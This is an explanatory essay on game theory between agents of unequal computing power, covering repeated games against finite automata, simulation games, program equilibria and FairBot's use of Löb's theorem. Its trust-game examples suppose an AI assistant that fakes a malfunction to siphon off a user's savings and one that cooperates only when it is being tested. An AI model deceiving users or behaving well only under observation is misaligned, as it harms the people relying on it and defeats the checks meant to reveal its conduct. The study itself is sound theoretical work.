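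The small agent can push its own average toward 3⅔ by moving p closer to 1/3, but it can't get more than that from a player able to secure 1 per round. These gains lower the pair's combined payoff, which is 4.8 per round when p is 0.4, compared with 6 under tit for tat. The large agent's skill at finding the best response therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that the payoffs are divided fairly.

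Suppose instead that the large agent always defected against any machine that offered it less than 3, and that the small agent knew this. The small agent would then do best with tit for tat, and each would get 3. But once a machine that offers less is in place, always defecting is not the large agent's best response, because it gets 1 per round instead of 1.2.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case with a computer virus. A researcher can release a virus that will cost both the researcher and a wealthy AI agent at least $150 million, unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. If the agent would wait for the virus and then compare its losses, the researcher can predict that it will pay, and so releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never faces the demand, but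 only because the researcher can foresee the refusal. A large agent that wants to deter a small one in this way must therefore make its refusal predictable.

A small agent's limits can also help both sides when they know how many rounds they will play. Two unlimited players should both defect in the last round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then has no reward, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Neyman explains that limiting the size of the players' machines, even to a very large size, can make cooperation possible again.

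For example, a small agent that plays tit for tat has too few states to count the rounds. In a game of 100 rounds, the large agent's best response is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round. The large agent then averages 3.01 and the small agent 2.97. Two players who followed the backward argument would average 1 each. If the small agent could count, it might defect in round 99, and then the large agent would have a reason to defect earlier.

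### Small agents that are hard to learn

Gilboa and Samet's result requires a connected machine because some machines can respond to a single move by defecting forever. One machine might do this if the other player cooperates in the first round, and another might do it if the other player defects. A player that can't tell which machine it faces has no safe first move, so no strategy is best against both.

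Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call such strategies vengeful. They solve the problem by allowing the unlimited player a grace period. Its strategy only has to do as well as any other strategy that made the same moves during some initial stretch of the game, so early damage doesn't count against it. By this weaker standard, one computer program eventually plays best against every finite automaton, connected or not. The program first tries to steer the automaton into a set of states that the automaton can never leave. Within that set the automaton is connected, so Gilboa and Samet's method works.

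The grace period is useful because the unlimited player has to learn the machine's rules by breaking them. A large agent that can read the machine's code in advance doesn't need a grace period, because it would see the permanent punishment before the first round and avoid triggering it. Permanent punishment is therefore more useful to a small agent that the large one can simulate, since the threat can work without being carried out.

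Learning by play can also take an extremely long time. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that works like a combination lock. It defects until the other player makes a particular series of moves, such as cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect. It then cooperates as long as the other player defects, and locks again if the other player cooperates. A player that knows the combination can therefore get 4 per round in the long run.

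A lock with n states has a combination of n − 1 moves, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations. For any strategy the large agent uses, at least one of these locks will stay closed for the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, and the large agent will get at most 1 in each of those rounds. With 31 states, that is more than a billion rounds. A large agent with the code could open the same lock in 30 moves. For a small agent that wants to keep its rule secret, withholding the code matters much more than having a complicated rule.

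In Matching Pennies, an unlimited player can learn to beat any finite automaton in a number of rounds polynomial in the machine's size, because the machine cannot reward or punish its opponent. An opponent that predicts the coin wins one point whether the machine shows heads or tails, and every wrong guess reveals something about the machine. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the large player can get at most 4 in a round if the machine cooperates and at most 1 if it defects. The machine can use this difference to hide a reward behind a long series of moves or to demand an unequal share.

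If the small player is somewhat more powerful than a finite automaton, the large player may be unable to find a best response. Fortnow and Whang construct such a small player for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its computing time in each round grows only as a fixed power of the round number, which computer scientists usually consider manageable. The small player divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase, it takes one program from a list of all possible programs and runs it for a set number of steps on the record of an earlier part of the game. If the program outputs the move that the large player made next, the small player defects for the whole phase. Otherwise, it cooperates throughout.

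If a program chooses the large player's moves, the opponent will keep catching it, because that program is on the list and the opponent returns to it infinitely often. When a phase ends, it makes up about half of the game so far, so a player that had been getting 4 per round and then got 1 throughout the phase would average about 2.5. No program can therefore do better than 2.5 in the long run. A strategy that gets 4 exists, but no computer can carry it out, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop. So having more computing power than the small player doesn't guarantee that the large player can exploit it. Fortnow and Whang also construct an opponent against which no strategy is best, because the reward keeps growing for as long as the player puts off collecting it.

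### Simulation in a conflict

When one player's gain is the other's loss, the small agent can't offer the large one a reason to cooperate. Gilboa and Samet show that in such a repeated game, the unlimited player can limit a finite automaton to its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. For a machine that plays Matching Pennies by a fixed rule, that level is a loss of one point in every round, which is what it gets once the large player has learned the rule.

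How much a large player gains by simulating a small one depends on how much larger it is. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied two players who each use a finite automaton, which they may choose at random. In Matching Pennies, the small player can defend itself by flipping a coin n times in advance, recording the results, and playing them in order, over and over. This takes n states. Ben-Porath proved that if the large player's machine has, say, n² or n³ states, its advantage shrinks to zero as n grows, so the small player averages about 0 per round, as it would if both players flipped coins.

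The proof relies on the machine's limited memory. Suppose n is 1,000 and the large player's machine has a million states. Whatever it has learned so far, it must begin each run of 1,000 rounds in one of these states, and each state leads to one way of guessing the run. The chance that a given way of guessing gets at least 600 of 1,000 coin flips right is below 1 in 480 million. The machine has at most a million ways of guessing, so the chance that any of them does this well on the small player's sequence is below 1 in 480.

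The large player gains a decisive advantage only when its size grows exponentially with n. According to a theorem Neyman gives, it can win nearly every round if its number of states grows somewhat faster than 2ⁿ. For a sequence of 1,000 flips, 2ⁿ has 302 digits. A machine of that size can keep guessing the small player's next moves until it guesses right, and then repeat the winning replies.

The large agent needs all these states only to identify the small agent's machine. Ben-Porath also showed that for any known machine, a machine of the same size can hold it to its security level. An agent that can read the recorded coin flips therefore needs no advantage in size. The random sequence protects the small agent only while the sequence is secret. A small agent whose code is open would have to make a new coin flip in every round, after the large agent has finished its simulation.

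Neyman applies these results to games that aren't pure conflicts. If the other players' machines aren't exponentially larger than a small player's, the small player's payoff in any equilibrium is at least roughly what it can guarantee itself by choosing its moves at random in the best proportions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it doesn't need randomness, because always defecting guarantees 1 per round. So in this game, a large agent can at worst deny a careful small one the benefits of cooperation.

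*Diagonalization* reaches a similar conclusion about conflicts outside such models. Against an adversary that predicts your every reaction, you can only choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But a real adversary has to do some work to reach that position. It must gather information about how you think and build a model of you, then run the model to get predictions, and finally search for things it could show or tell you that would make you act as it wants. Habryka proposes three defenses, each of which makes part of this work harder:

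- You can cut yourself off from sources of information that the adversary could control. It then has fewer ways to influence you and has to search harder for one that works.
- You can remove adversaries from your surroundings, so that they don't get the information they need to model you.
- You can act erratically, so that the adversary has to run its model many more times before it can rely on the predictions.

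Habryka admits that this picture leaves out many of the best strategies. It contains only two agents, so there is nobody to hire as an auditor and no friendly party to make a contract with. It also treats every interaction as a conflict, so it leaves out anything the small agent might gain from dealing with the large one.

That second omission matters a lot for a small agent that wants to cooperate. The person who writes 9 gets the money only if the large agent predicts the 9. If the person secretly chose a random number, the large agent could not adapt, and the two might easily ask for more than $10 in total. Tit for tat also works better when the other player understands it. A small agent therefore has to judge what kind of game it is in before it decides whether to hide or show its reasoning. It can also be in both kinds at once, for instance with a trading partner who would use the same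 information to cheat it.

### A large agent that learns from a weak predictor

In "agent simulates predictor", repeated play can stop the large agent from treating the small one's forecast as fixed. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, argued in an online discussion that a large agent that learns from experience will come to take one box if the weak predictor also learns from the agent's past choices.

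Such an agent starts with many hypotheses about its surroundings and relies on those that its observations support. A weak predictor is simple enough for one of these hypotheses to describe it. The large agent can therefore learn that if it takes one box for long enough, the predictor will start to fill that box. Fully understanding the predictor does not hurt the large agent here, because it then also understands that its current choice affects later predictions.

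The argument depends on the large agent caring enough about later rounds. Suppose it values a dollar in the next round at d dollars now, and the predictor expects it to repeat its last choice. Taking one box costs the agent $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the next round, so it is worthwhile whenever d is above 0.001. If the predictor instead needs to see 100 rounds of one-boxing before it fills the box, always taking one box beats always taking both only if d¹⁰⁰ is above 0.001, which requires d to be above about 0.93. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit for tat, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, so d must be above 1/3.

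It also assumes that the predictor responds to what the agent does. If the predictor only analyzes the agent's code and ignores its choices, Kosoy expects the agent to learn to take both boxes. Kosoy doubted that this version of the problem is fair, and half-jokingly proposed a one-line "predictor" that always defects, with a code comment explaining that it defects only because it knows you will.

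Another participant objected that an agent might face such a problem for the last time, with no later rounds to influence. If the predictor has the agent's code and some time to think, it could foresee that the agent will take both boxes in that round. If both sides know which round is the last, the expectation of two-boxing can spread back through the earlier rounds, as defection does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The participant thought an agent could avoid this by practicing on smaller problems until it learned to decide early, while the predictor could still follow its reasoning.

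Kosoy replied that the agent must somehow know that the predictor will be right the first time. The agent might learn this by meeting many predictors one after another, but then it would also learn that one-boxing leads them to fill the box. This reply seems right for an agent that learns only from experience. The reply doesn't help an agent that has no comparable experience when it meets its first predictor, and Drescher's original problem can be read as such a case.

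Later in the exchange, Kosoy described a version in which the predictor does read the large agent's code. The two play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the large agent's internal state and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds if the predictor has enough computing resources to run every program the large agent runs in that round. The predictor then makes the move it expects from the large agent. If the simulation fails, we can assume the predictor defects.

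The large agent can then learn that if it cooperates and avoids programs that require a lot of computation, the predictor will cooperate too. This guarantees it a payoff of 3 per round, and if it has no way to exploit the predictor, it can't do better. It will therefore settle on cooperating and avoiding those programs. To learn this, it must be able to consider that running a program might have effects beyond the program's output, an assumption Kosoy regards as realistic anyway.

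The large agent might also work out exactly how the predictor's move depends on the large agent's own internal state. But it still wouldn't know which state it will be in, so this knowledge alone guarantees it only the 1 point from mutual defection. A learner of Kosoy's kind acts on whichever hypothesis guarantees it the most, so it would keep cooperating.

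## When simulating the other player helps and when it harms

### Paying to learn the other player's move

So far, we have assumed that the large agent always simulates the small one and loses no payoff by doing so. Kovařík and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their "simulation games", one player in an ordinary two-player game has the extra option to give up c units of payoff, learn the move the other player is about to make, and play the best response to it. The other player knows that this option exists but can't tell whether it has been used.

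The main example is about trust. Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest, and a company called Bobble offers an AI assistant to manage them. If Alice hands over the money and the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble might have instructed the AI to defect by pretending to malfunction while siphoning off all $150,000. Alice can also walk out and keep her savings. The table gives the gains and losses in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

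| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice were certain to trust the AI, Bobble would make it defect, because Bobble would then get 150 instead of 25. Alice foresees this and walks out, so both get nothing.

Bobble now shares enough of the AI's code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and find out what it will do. If it will cooperate, Alice trusts it and ends up with $18,000. If it will defect, she walks out and loses only the fee.

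Bobble can't promise to cooperate every time, because Alice would then trust blindly to save the fee, and Bobble would be tempted to defect again. In the cooperative equilibrium, both therefore randomize, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between two options.

- The AI defects with probability 7/100. Blind trust and simulation differ for Alice in only two ways: simulation costs 7, and it saves her 100 whenever the AI would have defected. If d is the probability of defection, the two are equally good when 100d = 7.
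- Alice simulates with probability 5/6. A cooperating AI earns Bobble 25 whether or not she looks. A defecting AI earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she looks. If t is the probability of blind trust, the two are equally good when 150t = 25, so t = 1/6.

Alice's average gain is 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25, or $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000. Their combined gain is $8,750 less than the full profit. About $5,800 of that difference goes to the programmer, and the rest is profit they lose when Alice catches a defecting AI and walks out. She hands her savings to a defecting AI about once in 86 deals.

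The bad outcome is still possible. If Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, a simulation isn't worth $7,000 to her, so she walks out without running one.

### What a lower price changes

Alice simulates with probability 5/6 whenever the programmer's fee is between zero and $20,000. Her probability doesn't change with the fee because it has to keep Bobble indifferent, and Bobble doesn't pay the programmer. A lower fee makes the AI more honest, because a lower rate of defection is then enough to justify paying for the simulation.

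| Price of simulating | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice gains | Bobble gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| above $20,000 | at least 20% | never | $0 | $0 |

Kovařík and colleagues prove that other games follow the same pattern. The equilibria can change abruptly at only finitely many simulation prices. Between one such price and the next, the simulator's probabilities stay constant while the simulated player's change linearly with the price. Alice would simulate less often if Bobble had less to gain by cheating. If a defecting AI earned Bobble only $50,000, she would need to simulate only half the time.

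If someone paid Alice to simulate, she would always do it. Bobble would then be a first mover, like the person who writes 9 in the bargaining game, and its best choice would be to cooperate every time.

### Whose temptation simulation removes

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the large agent defects whatever it learns, so it gains nothing by simulating the small agent.

The trust game turns out differently from the Prisoner's Dilemma because only the simulated player, Bobble, is tempted to cheat, and the risk of being simulated deters it. If Bobble cooperates, Alice's best response is to trust it, which is also what Bobble wants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players are tempted to cheat, and simulation does not deter the simulator.

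This difference gives a general test: would both players do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player had to fix a definite move first and the other then played its best response? Kovařík and colleagues call a game that passes this test a generalized trust game. They prove, given a condition that rules out certain ties, that simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in such a game if it takes little enough from the simulator's payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails the test because a player who moves first still gets 1, the same as in the game's equilibrium.

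Simulation can also help players who only need to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but going after it alone yields nothing, so both may settle for hares. If one hunter is sure to simulate the other, the other can safely choose the stag.

All this works only if the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from the real interaction. Otherwise Bobble could build an AI that cooperates only when someone is testing it. Alice also needs the code that will handle her money, but Bobble might give her fake code or change the real code afterwards.

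### Games in which simulation does harm

In the Commitment Game, another example from Kovařík and colleagues, the simulator chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so the row player plays Down. The row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1.

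A column player who expects to be simulated predicts that Left will lead to Down, for a payoff of 1, and that Right will lead to Up, for a payoff of 2. So the column player chooses Right, and the simulator gets 1 instead of 2.

The simulator can't escape this equilibrium by choosing not to simulate, because once the column player has settled on Right, Up is the best reply with or without a simulation. If simulating slightly reduces the simulator's payoff, the simulator in this equilibrium simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up. That is just enough to deter Left, which would give the column player 3 when the simulator plays Up without simulating and 1 when it simulates, for an average of 2.

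The original equilibrium also still exists unless someone pays the simulator to simulate. But when simulation is free, this equilibrium is fragile, because simulating first is better than playing Down blindly if there is any chance that the column player will choose Right by mistake. The simulator would therefore be better off if everyone knew that it couldn't simulate.

In a game of pure conflict, simulation can harm only the simulated player. In other games it can hurt both players, if cooperation depends on one of them keeping a secret. Suppose a founder invites a partner into a business that will earn each of them 100. The partner will put their share in an account protected by a four-letter password, which the founder could try to guess. A correct guess gives the founder 200 and the partner −10, while a wrong guess sends the founder to jail, for a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible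 passwords, the founder won't try, so the partner can safely accept.

If the founder could simulate the partner for less than 100, stealing would be profitable. The partner would foresee this and turn down the business, so each would miss out on earning 100. Without simulation, the founder would have no profitable way to cheat.

Another example combines both effects, so the best price for simulation is an intermediate one. Alice decides whether to deal with Bob. If she does, Bob chooses between the joint business, including the password, and a guessing game that strongly favors him, in which Alice has to guess a number he has picked from a huge range. He pays her 150 if she is right, and she pays him 150 if she is wrong.

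If simulation is too expensive to use, Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice walks out. If it is free, Alice would win the guessing game and steal Bob's share of the business, so Bob walks out. At a price of 101, simulation costs slightly more than the 100 it would let Alice steal, but much less than the 300 she would gain in the guessing game by winning 150 instead of losing 150.

Alice has to decide whether to simulate before she knows what Bob has chosen, so both still act at random. If Bob picks the guessing game with probability g, simulation is worth an average of 100(1 − g) + 300g = 100 + 200g to Alice, which equals 101 when g = 1/200. If Alice simulates with probability s, the business earns Bob about 100(1 − s), counting his payoff after a theft as zero, and the guessing game earns him 150 − 300s. These are equal when s = 1/4. Alice then averages 98.75 and Bob 75. Both would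 get nothing if the price were very high or zero.

Kovařík and colleagues show that, for games in general, there is no known fast way to work out whether simulation can benefit both players. But if simulation takes few resources and the payoffs contain no coincidences such as exact ties, a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. A designer could therefore usually check a particular game before letting one player simulate the other.

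### Learning the odds but not the draw

Alice's programmer could predict the AI's exact move, even when the AI chose at random. This is unrealistic if the AI has a source of randomness that nobody else can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator that learns only the probability of each move. Knowing the probabilities is useless against a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each, whereas predicting the robot's exact move would win every round.

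In a slightly different trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she does and the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob gains $100,000 and Alice loses the same amount. She can pay $2,000 to learn the robot's probability of cooperating before she decides.

If Bob replaced a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, Alice would still lend, because she would gain $18,800 on average before the fee. Bob therefore has a reason to keep lowering the probability. If the robot cooperates with probability p, lending brings Alice 20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100 on average, in thousands of dollars. This covers the fee as long as p is at least 85%.

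Bob can lower p further because Alice has already paid the fee when she decides whether to lend. She will lend as long as 120p − 100 is not negative, so p can fall to 83⅓%. At that point she gains nothing on average from lending, so paying for a simulation would leave her $2,000 worse off. She therefore stops simulating, which leaves Bob no reason to cooperate, and she walks out.

Bobble's AI also defected some of the time, but Alice caught it whenever she simulated it. In this case, she learns from simulating only that there is a risk she is willing to take.

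A theorem in the same paper extends this failure to every finite game in which the simulator moves first, the simulated player sees that move before responding, and no alternative to that response would be better for both players. In any such game, learning the other player's probabilities creates no equilibrium that makes both players better off, however easy it is to learn them. Lending is such a game, because the robot acts after Alice has decided.

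The proof uses the fact that a program which sees the simulator's move can respond to each move differently. Suppose Bob wants Alice to make one particular move. His program can respond as harshly as possible to all her other moves, which makes the one he wants more attractive to her without increasing its reward. He can then cut her reward for that move to what she could have guaranteed herself anyway. In any equilibrium he must do so, because otherwise he could gain by cutting it further. Alice then can't recover the fee for simulating, so she doesn't simulate.

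Alice does better if she has a middle option that the robot can't detect. Suppose she can secretly register her business where taxes are higher but banks are more secure. With this partial trust, Alice and Bob each earn $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses $25,000 to Bob if it defects. Her average payoff, in thousands of dollars, is 10p − 25(1 − p) = 35p − 25. Full trust is better for her only when p is above 75/85, or about 88.2%.

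Bob wants full trust, so he won't let the robot's cooperation rate fall below 88.2%. Alice then gains about $5,900 before the simulation fee, enough to make simulation worthwhile. In one equilibrium with a $2,000 fee, Bob submits the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and otherwise submits one that always defects. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise chooses partial trust. On average, she gains about $3,400 and Bob gains about $17,200.

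Learning only the probabilities of the partner's moves also has an advantage, because the partner can still keep some secrets. If the partner generates a password at random, simulation reveals only that all passwords are equally likely. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct games in which simulation makes both players better off if it reveals the probabilities, but not if it reveals the exact move.

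### Programs that simulate each other and stop at random

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) describes a program that can simulate a copy of itself without looping forever. The program, called ε-grounded FairBot, follows two rules, where ε (epsilon) is a small probability:

- With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
- Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy the move it makes.

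When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has probability ε of stopping it. The probability of exactly k simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏ × ε, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01. The chance that the chain continues past k simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏ⁺¹, which shrinks toward zero as k grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

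The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the move of the program it ran. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore cooperate every time, not just with probability ε.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes the pair as a Nash equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. Suppose one owner submits a program that defects against FairBot with probability q. FairBot then defects with probability (1 − ε)q, so the other program averages

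3[1 − (1 − ε)q] + q = 3 − (2 − 3ε)q.

This is less than 3 whenever q is above zero and ε is below 2/3. When ε is 0.01, a program that always defects gets 1.03.

FairBot succeeds in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it copies the move it sees instead of playing its best response, and because the opponent's owner can read this rule in the code. A large agent that simulated FairBot and then played its best response would always defect, and would also get 1.03.

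The program is close to tit for tat, except that its "rounds" take place inside the simulations. *Robust program equilibrium* applies the same method to other two-player games, turning strategies for repeated play into programs for a single game. The programs inherit the strategies' properties. For example, tit for tat loses slightly to a player who always defects, because it cooperates in the first round, and FairBot has the same weakness.

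FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 where it could get 4. Oesterheld told Filan that this is hard to fix, but that whether it is a fault depends on where the opponent came from. If the opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, FairBot gains nothing by giving up the point. A strategic opponent, however, might pick its program at random from a series. The first program always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that exploits the first would lose the second's cooperation.

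The long chain of simulations also wastes computing time, especially when ε is very small. Oesterheld suggested that a program could recognize another FairBot and draw the length of the chain at random instead of running the simulations. FairBot can also cooperate with programs that look for proofs instead of running simulations. For example, a program may cooperate if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. It can prove this about FairBot because FairBot either cooperates anyway or copies its opponent's move.

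### What randomly stopping programs can achieve

The original design works badly with three players if each program simulates both of the others. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average. When ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one, so the runs can multiply without end. With ε at 0.1, the process finishes only one time in nine.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) have each program randomly pick its round in an imaginary repeated game. The program reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 until it finds one below ε, and its round is the count of numbers before that one. If the count is zero, the program acts without simulating. Otherwise, it runs all the programs with the beginning of the list removed, which puts them in earlier rounds. It can then respond to the whole history of simulated moves instead of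 only one opponent's last move.

Many of these runs are duplicates. If the programs repeat them, the average running time is infinite when ε is small, even though the programs finish with probability 1. Storing and reusing the results makes the average finite, and it then grows only as a fixed power of 1/ε, provided that each program's rule for responding to a history is quick to compute.

The payoffs that such programs can support depend on whether they read the same random list. If they do, they can support any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to. Tennenholtz reached about the same range with programs that compare text, but here an extra space in one program does not break the agreement.

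If each program has its own random list, the range is smaller. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split and everyone gets 9. When several pirates defect, only the first two in numerical order get 14.

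Suppose all three programs are meant to cooperate, but pirate 1 submits one that defects with probability 3/4. The program can base this choice on a random number that stays the same in every simulation a given opponent runs, so running more simulations doesn't help that opponent. Each of the other two pirates therefore detects defection with probability at most 3/4. They use separate lists of random numbers, so one may detect defection when the other doesn't, or when pirate 1 actually cooperates.

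If pirate 1 defects, it averages 10.75 pieces when the other pirates respond to a detected defection by hiring a lawyer, and about 10.66 when they respond by defecting. Both are more than the 10 pieces it gets from full cooperation, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. With a shared list, the pirates would all detect the same defections, and full cooperation could be stable.

The limitation doesn't affect games in which each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on one player's move. In these games, programs with separate lists can support every combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by randomizing independently, again as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here is such a game, because a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself.

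Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared randomness, a broad class of programs that learn about their opponents only by running them cannot secure full cooperation among the pirates. Researchers don't yet know exactly which outcomes such programs can support. But some of these programs do better than the design with random rounds, including in a game that suits a large and a small agent.

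In this game, the large agent has $3, which it can keep or send to the small one. Sending doubles the money to $6. The small agent can then keep it all, or keep $2 and return $4. Suppose the large agent's program runs the small one's program once and sends the money if that run returns the $4. If the small agent is greedy (keeps all $6) with probability q, it receives the money with probability 1 − q and then gets 2 + 4q on average. Its average payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which is highest, at $2.25, when q is 1/4, so it has a reason to be greedy a quarter of the time.

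Now suppose the large agent runs the program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4. The small agent's average payoff becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³, which is below 2 for every q above zero, so the small agent does best by submitting a program that always returns the $4.

The large agent would do worse than under the two-run rule if it knew q exactly and played its best response. It would send the money whenever q was at most 1/4, because it would still get back at least $3 on average, and the small agent could exploit this. The two-run rule gives the small agent a reason never to be greedy, because it sometimes rejects a program that would have been worth trusting.

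## How short proofs can secure cooperation

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

The ε-grounded FairBot runs its opponent to find out what the opponent will do. The original FairBot, which grew out of an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, instead reads the opponent's code and searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

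FairBot can easily prove that a program consisting of the single line "cooperate" will cooperate. It can't prove this of a program that always defects, because PA proves only true statements. The outcome is much harder to see when two FairBots meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation would fit both rules, but mutual defection seems to fit them too, and one might expect the two searches to depend on each other circularly and find no proof.

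Both searches succeed, because of a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Let □P stand for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is then:

*If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.*

In words, if PA can prove that a proof of P would guarantee P, then PA can prove P. Although we trust PA to prove only truths, PA can't prove this about itself in general. It can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can prove anyway. Gödel's theorem that PA can't prove its own consistency is the special case in which P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. "If PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "PA is consistent", so if PA could prove its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

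Usually, a proof of a statement has no influence on whether the statement is true. FairBots are unusual because a proof that they will cooperate makes them cooperate, and PA can establish this from their code. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation in five lines, each of which PA can prove:

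1. □A → B, and □B → A. These are the two programs' rules.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two rules.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each program finds the proof it was looking for, and each owner gets 3. Only the first line of the argument depends on the programs, and only on what they do, so two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, unlike programs that cooperate only if their texts match.

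The derivation does not show how Löb's theorem avoids the endless circle. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) outline the proof for this case in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If PA proves this sentence, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences.

Let Ψ be the statement that if PA proves Ψ, both programs cooperate. Suppose PA proves Ψ. PA can check its own finished proofs, so it also proves that it proves Ψ. From these two facts, PA can conclude that both programs cooperate, and if PA proves that they cooperate, they do. So if PA proves Ψ, the programs cooperate, which establishes Ψ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves Ψ, and the programs cooperate. The argument has a fixed length because Ψ refers to itself, which avoids having to write out what the first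 program proves about what the second proves about the first, and so on.

### What an opponent can gain against FairBot

FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate. As long as PA proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate, so FairBot never gets the payoff of 0.

An opponent earns at most 3 against FairBot if it cooperates, and 1 if it defects, because FairBot then defects too. A second FairBot earns exactly 3, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

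Once FairBot has found a proof that its opponent cooperates, it could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. But if its owner changes the code so that it defects when it finds such a proof, the changed program defects in every case. An unchanged FairBot playing against it can't find a proof that the changed program cooperates, so it defects too, and both get 1.

### Fitting the proof into a budget

Real programs have limited proof budgets, so Critch studied a FairBot that defects if it finds no proof within a budget of k characters. (Critch and colleagues call this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".)

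If the budget is too small, the search fails even in the simplest cases. A proof that a one-line cooperator cooperates takes more than ten characters, so a FairBot with a ten-character budget would defect against that cooperator. Critch and colleagues consider a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, more than enough to prove simple facts of this kind.

Löb's theorem isn't enough to show that two FairBots with limited budgets cooperate, because it guarantees that a proof exists without limiting its length. Raising the budget k doesn't obviously help, because k is part of the programs' code, so changing it changes the programs and the statement they have to prove.

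Critch's bounded version of the theorem deals with both problems. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let □ₙP mean that the proof system has a proof of P with at most n characters. Let f(k) be a computable function that increases with k and grows faster than the logarithm of k. The theorem is then:

*Suppose the system proves that, for every k above some number k₁, □ₙp[k] → p[k], where n = f(k). Then there is a number k₂ such that the system proves p[k] for every k above k₂.*

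For two FairBots with budget k, let p[k] be the statement that both cooperate. Suppose p[k] has a proof of at most k/2 characters. Adding a fixed number of characters, c, turns it into a proof that the first program cooperates, or into a proof that the second does. Both proofs fit within the budget if k is at least 2c, so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and therefore cooperates itself. A proof of p[k] with at most k/2 characters would therefore make p[k] true, which is the condition in the theorem. The theorem then implies that the two programs cooperate for every k above some threshold.

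The threshold exists because the proof grows much more slowly than the budget k. Most of the proof is a general argument that stays the same for every k. The rest applies this argument to one particular k, and its length depends on how many digits k has. Suppose, for illustration, that the general argument takes 10,000 characters and each digit of k adds 100. The proof then takes 10,500 characters for any five-digit k, so it doesn't fit in a budget of 10,000 but does fit in a budget of 20,000.

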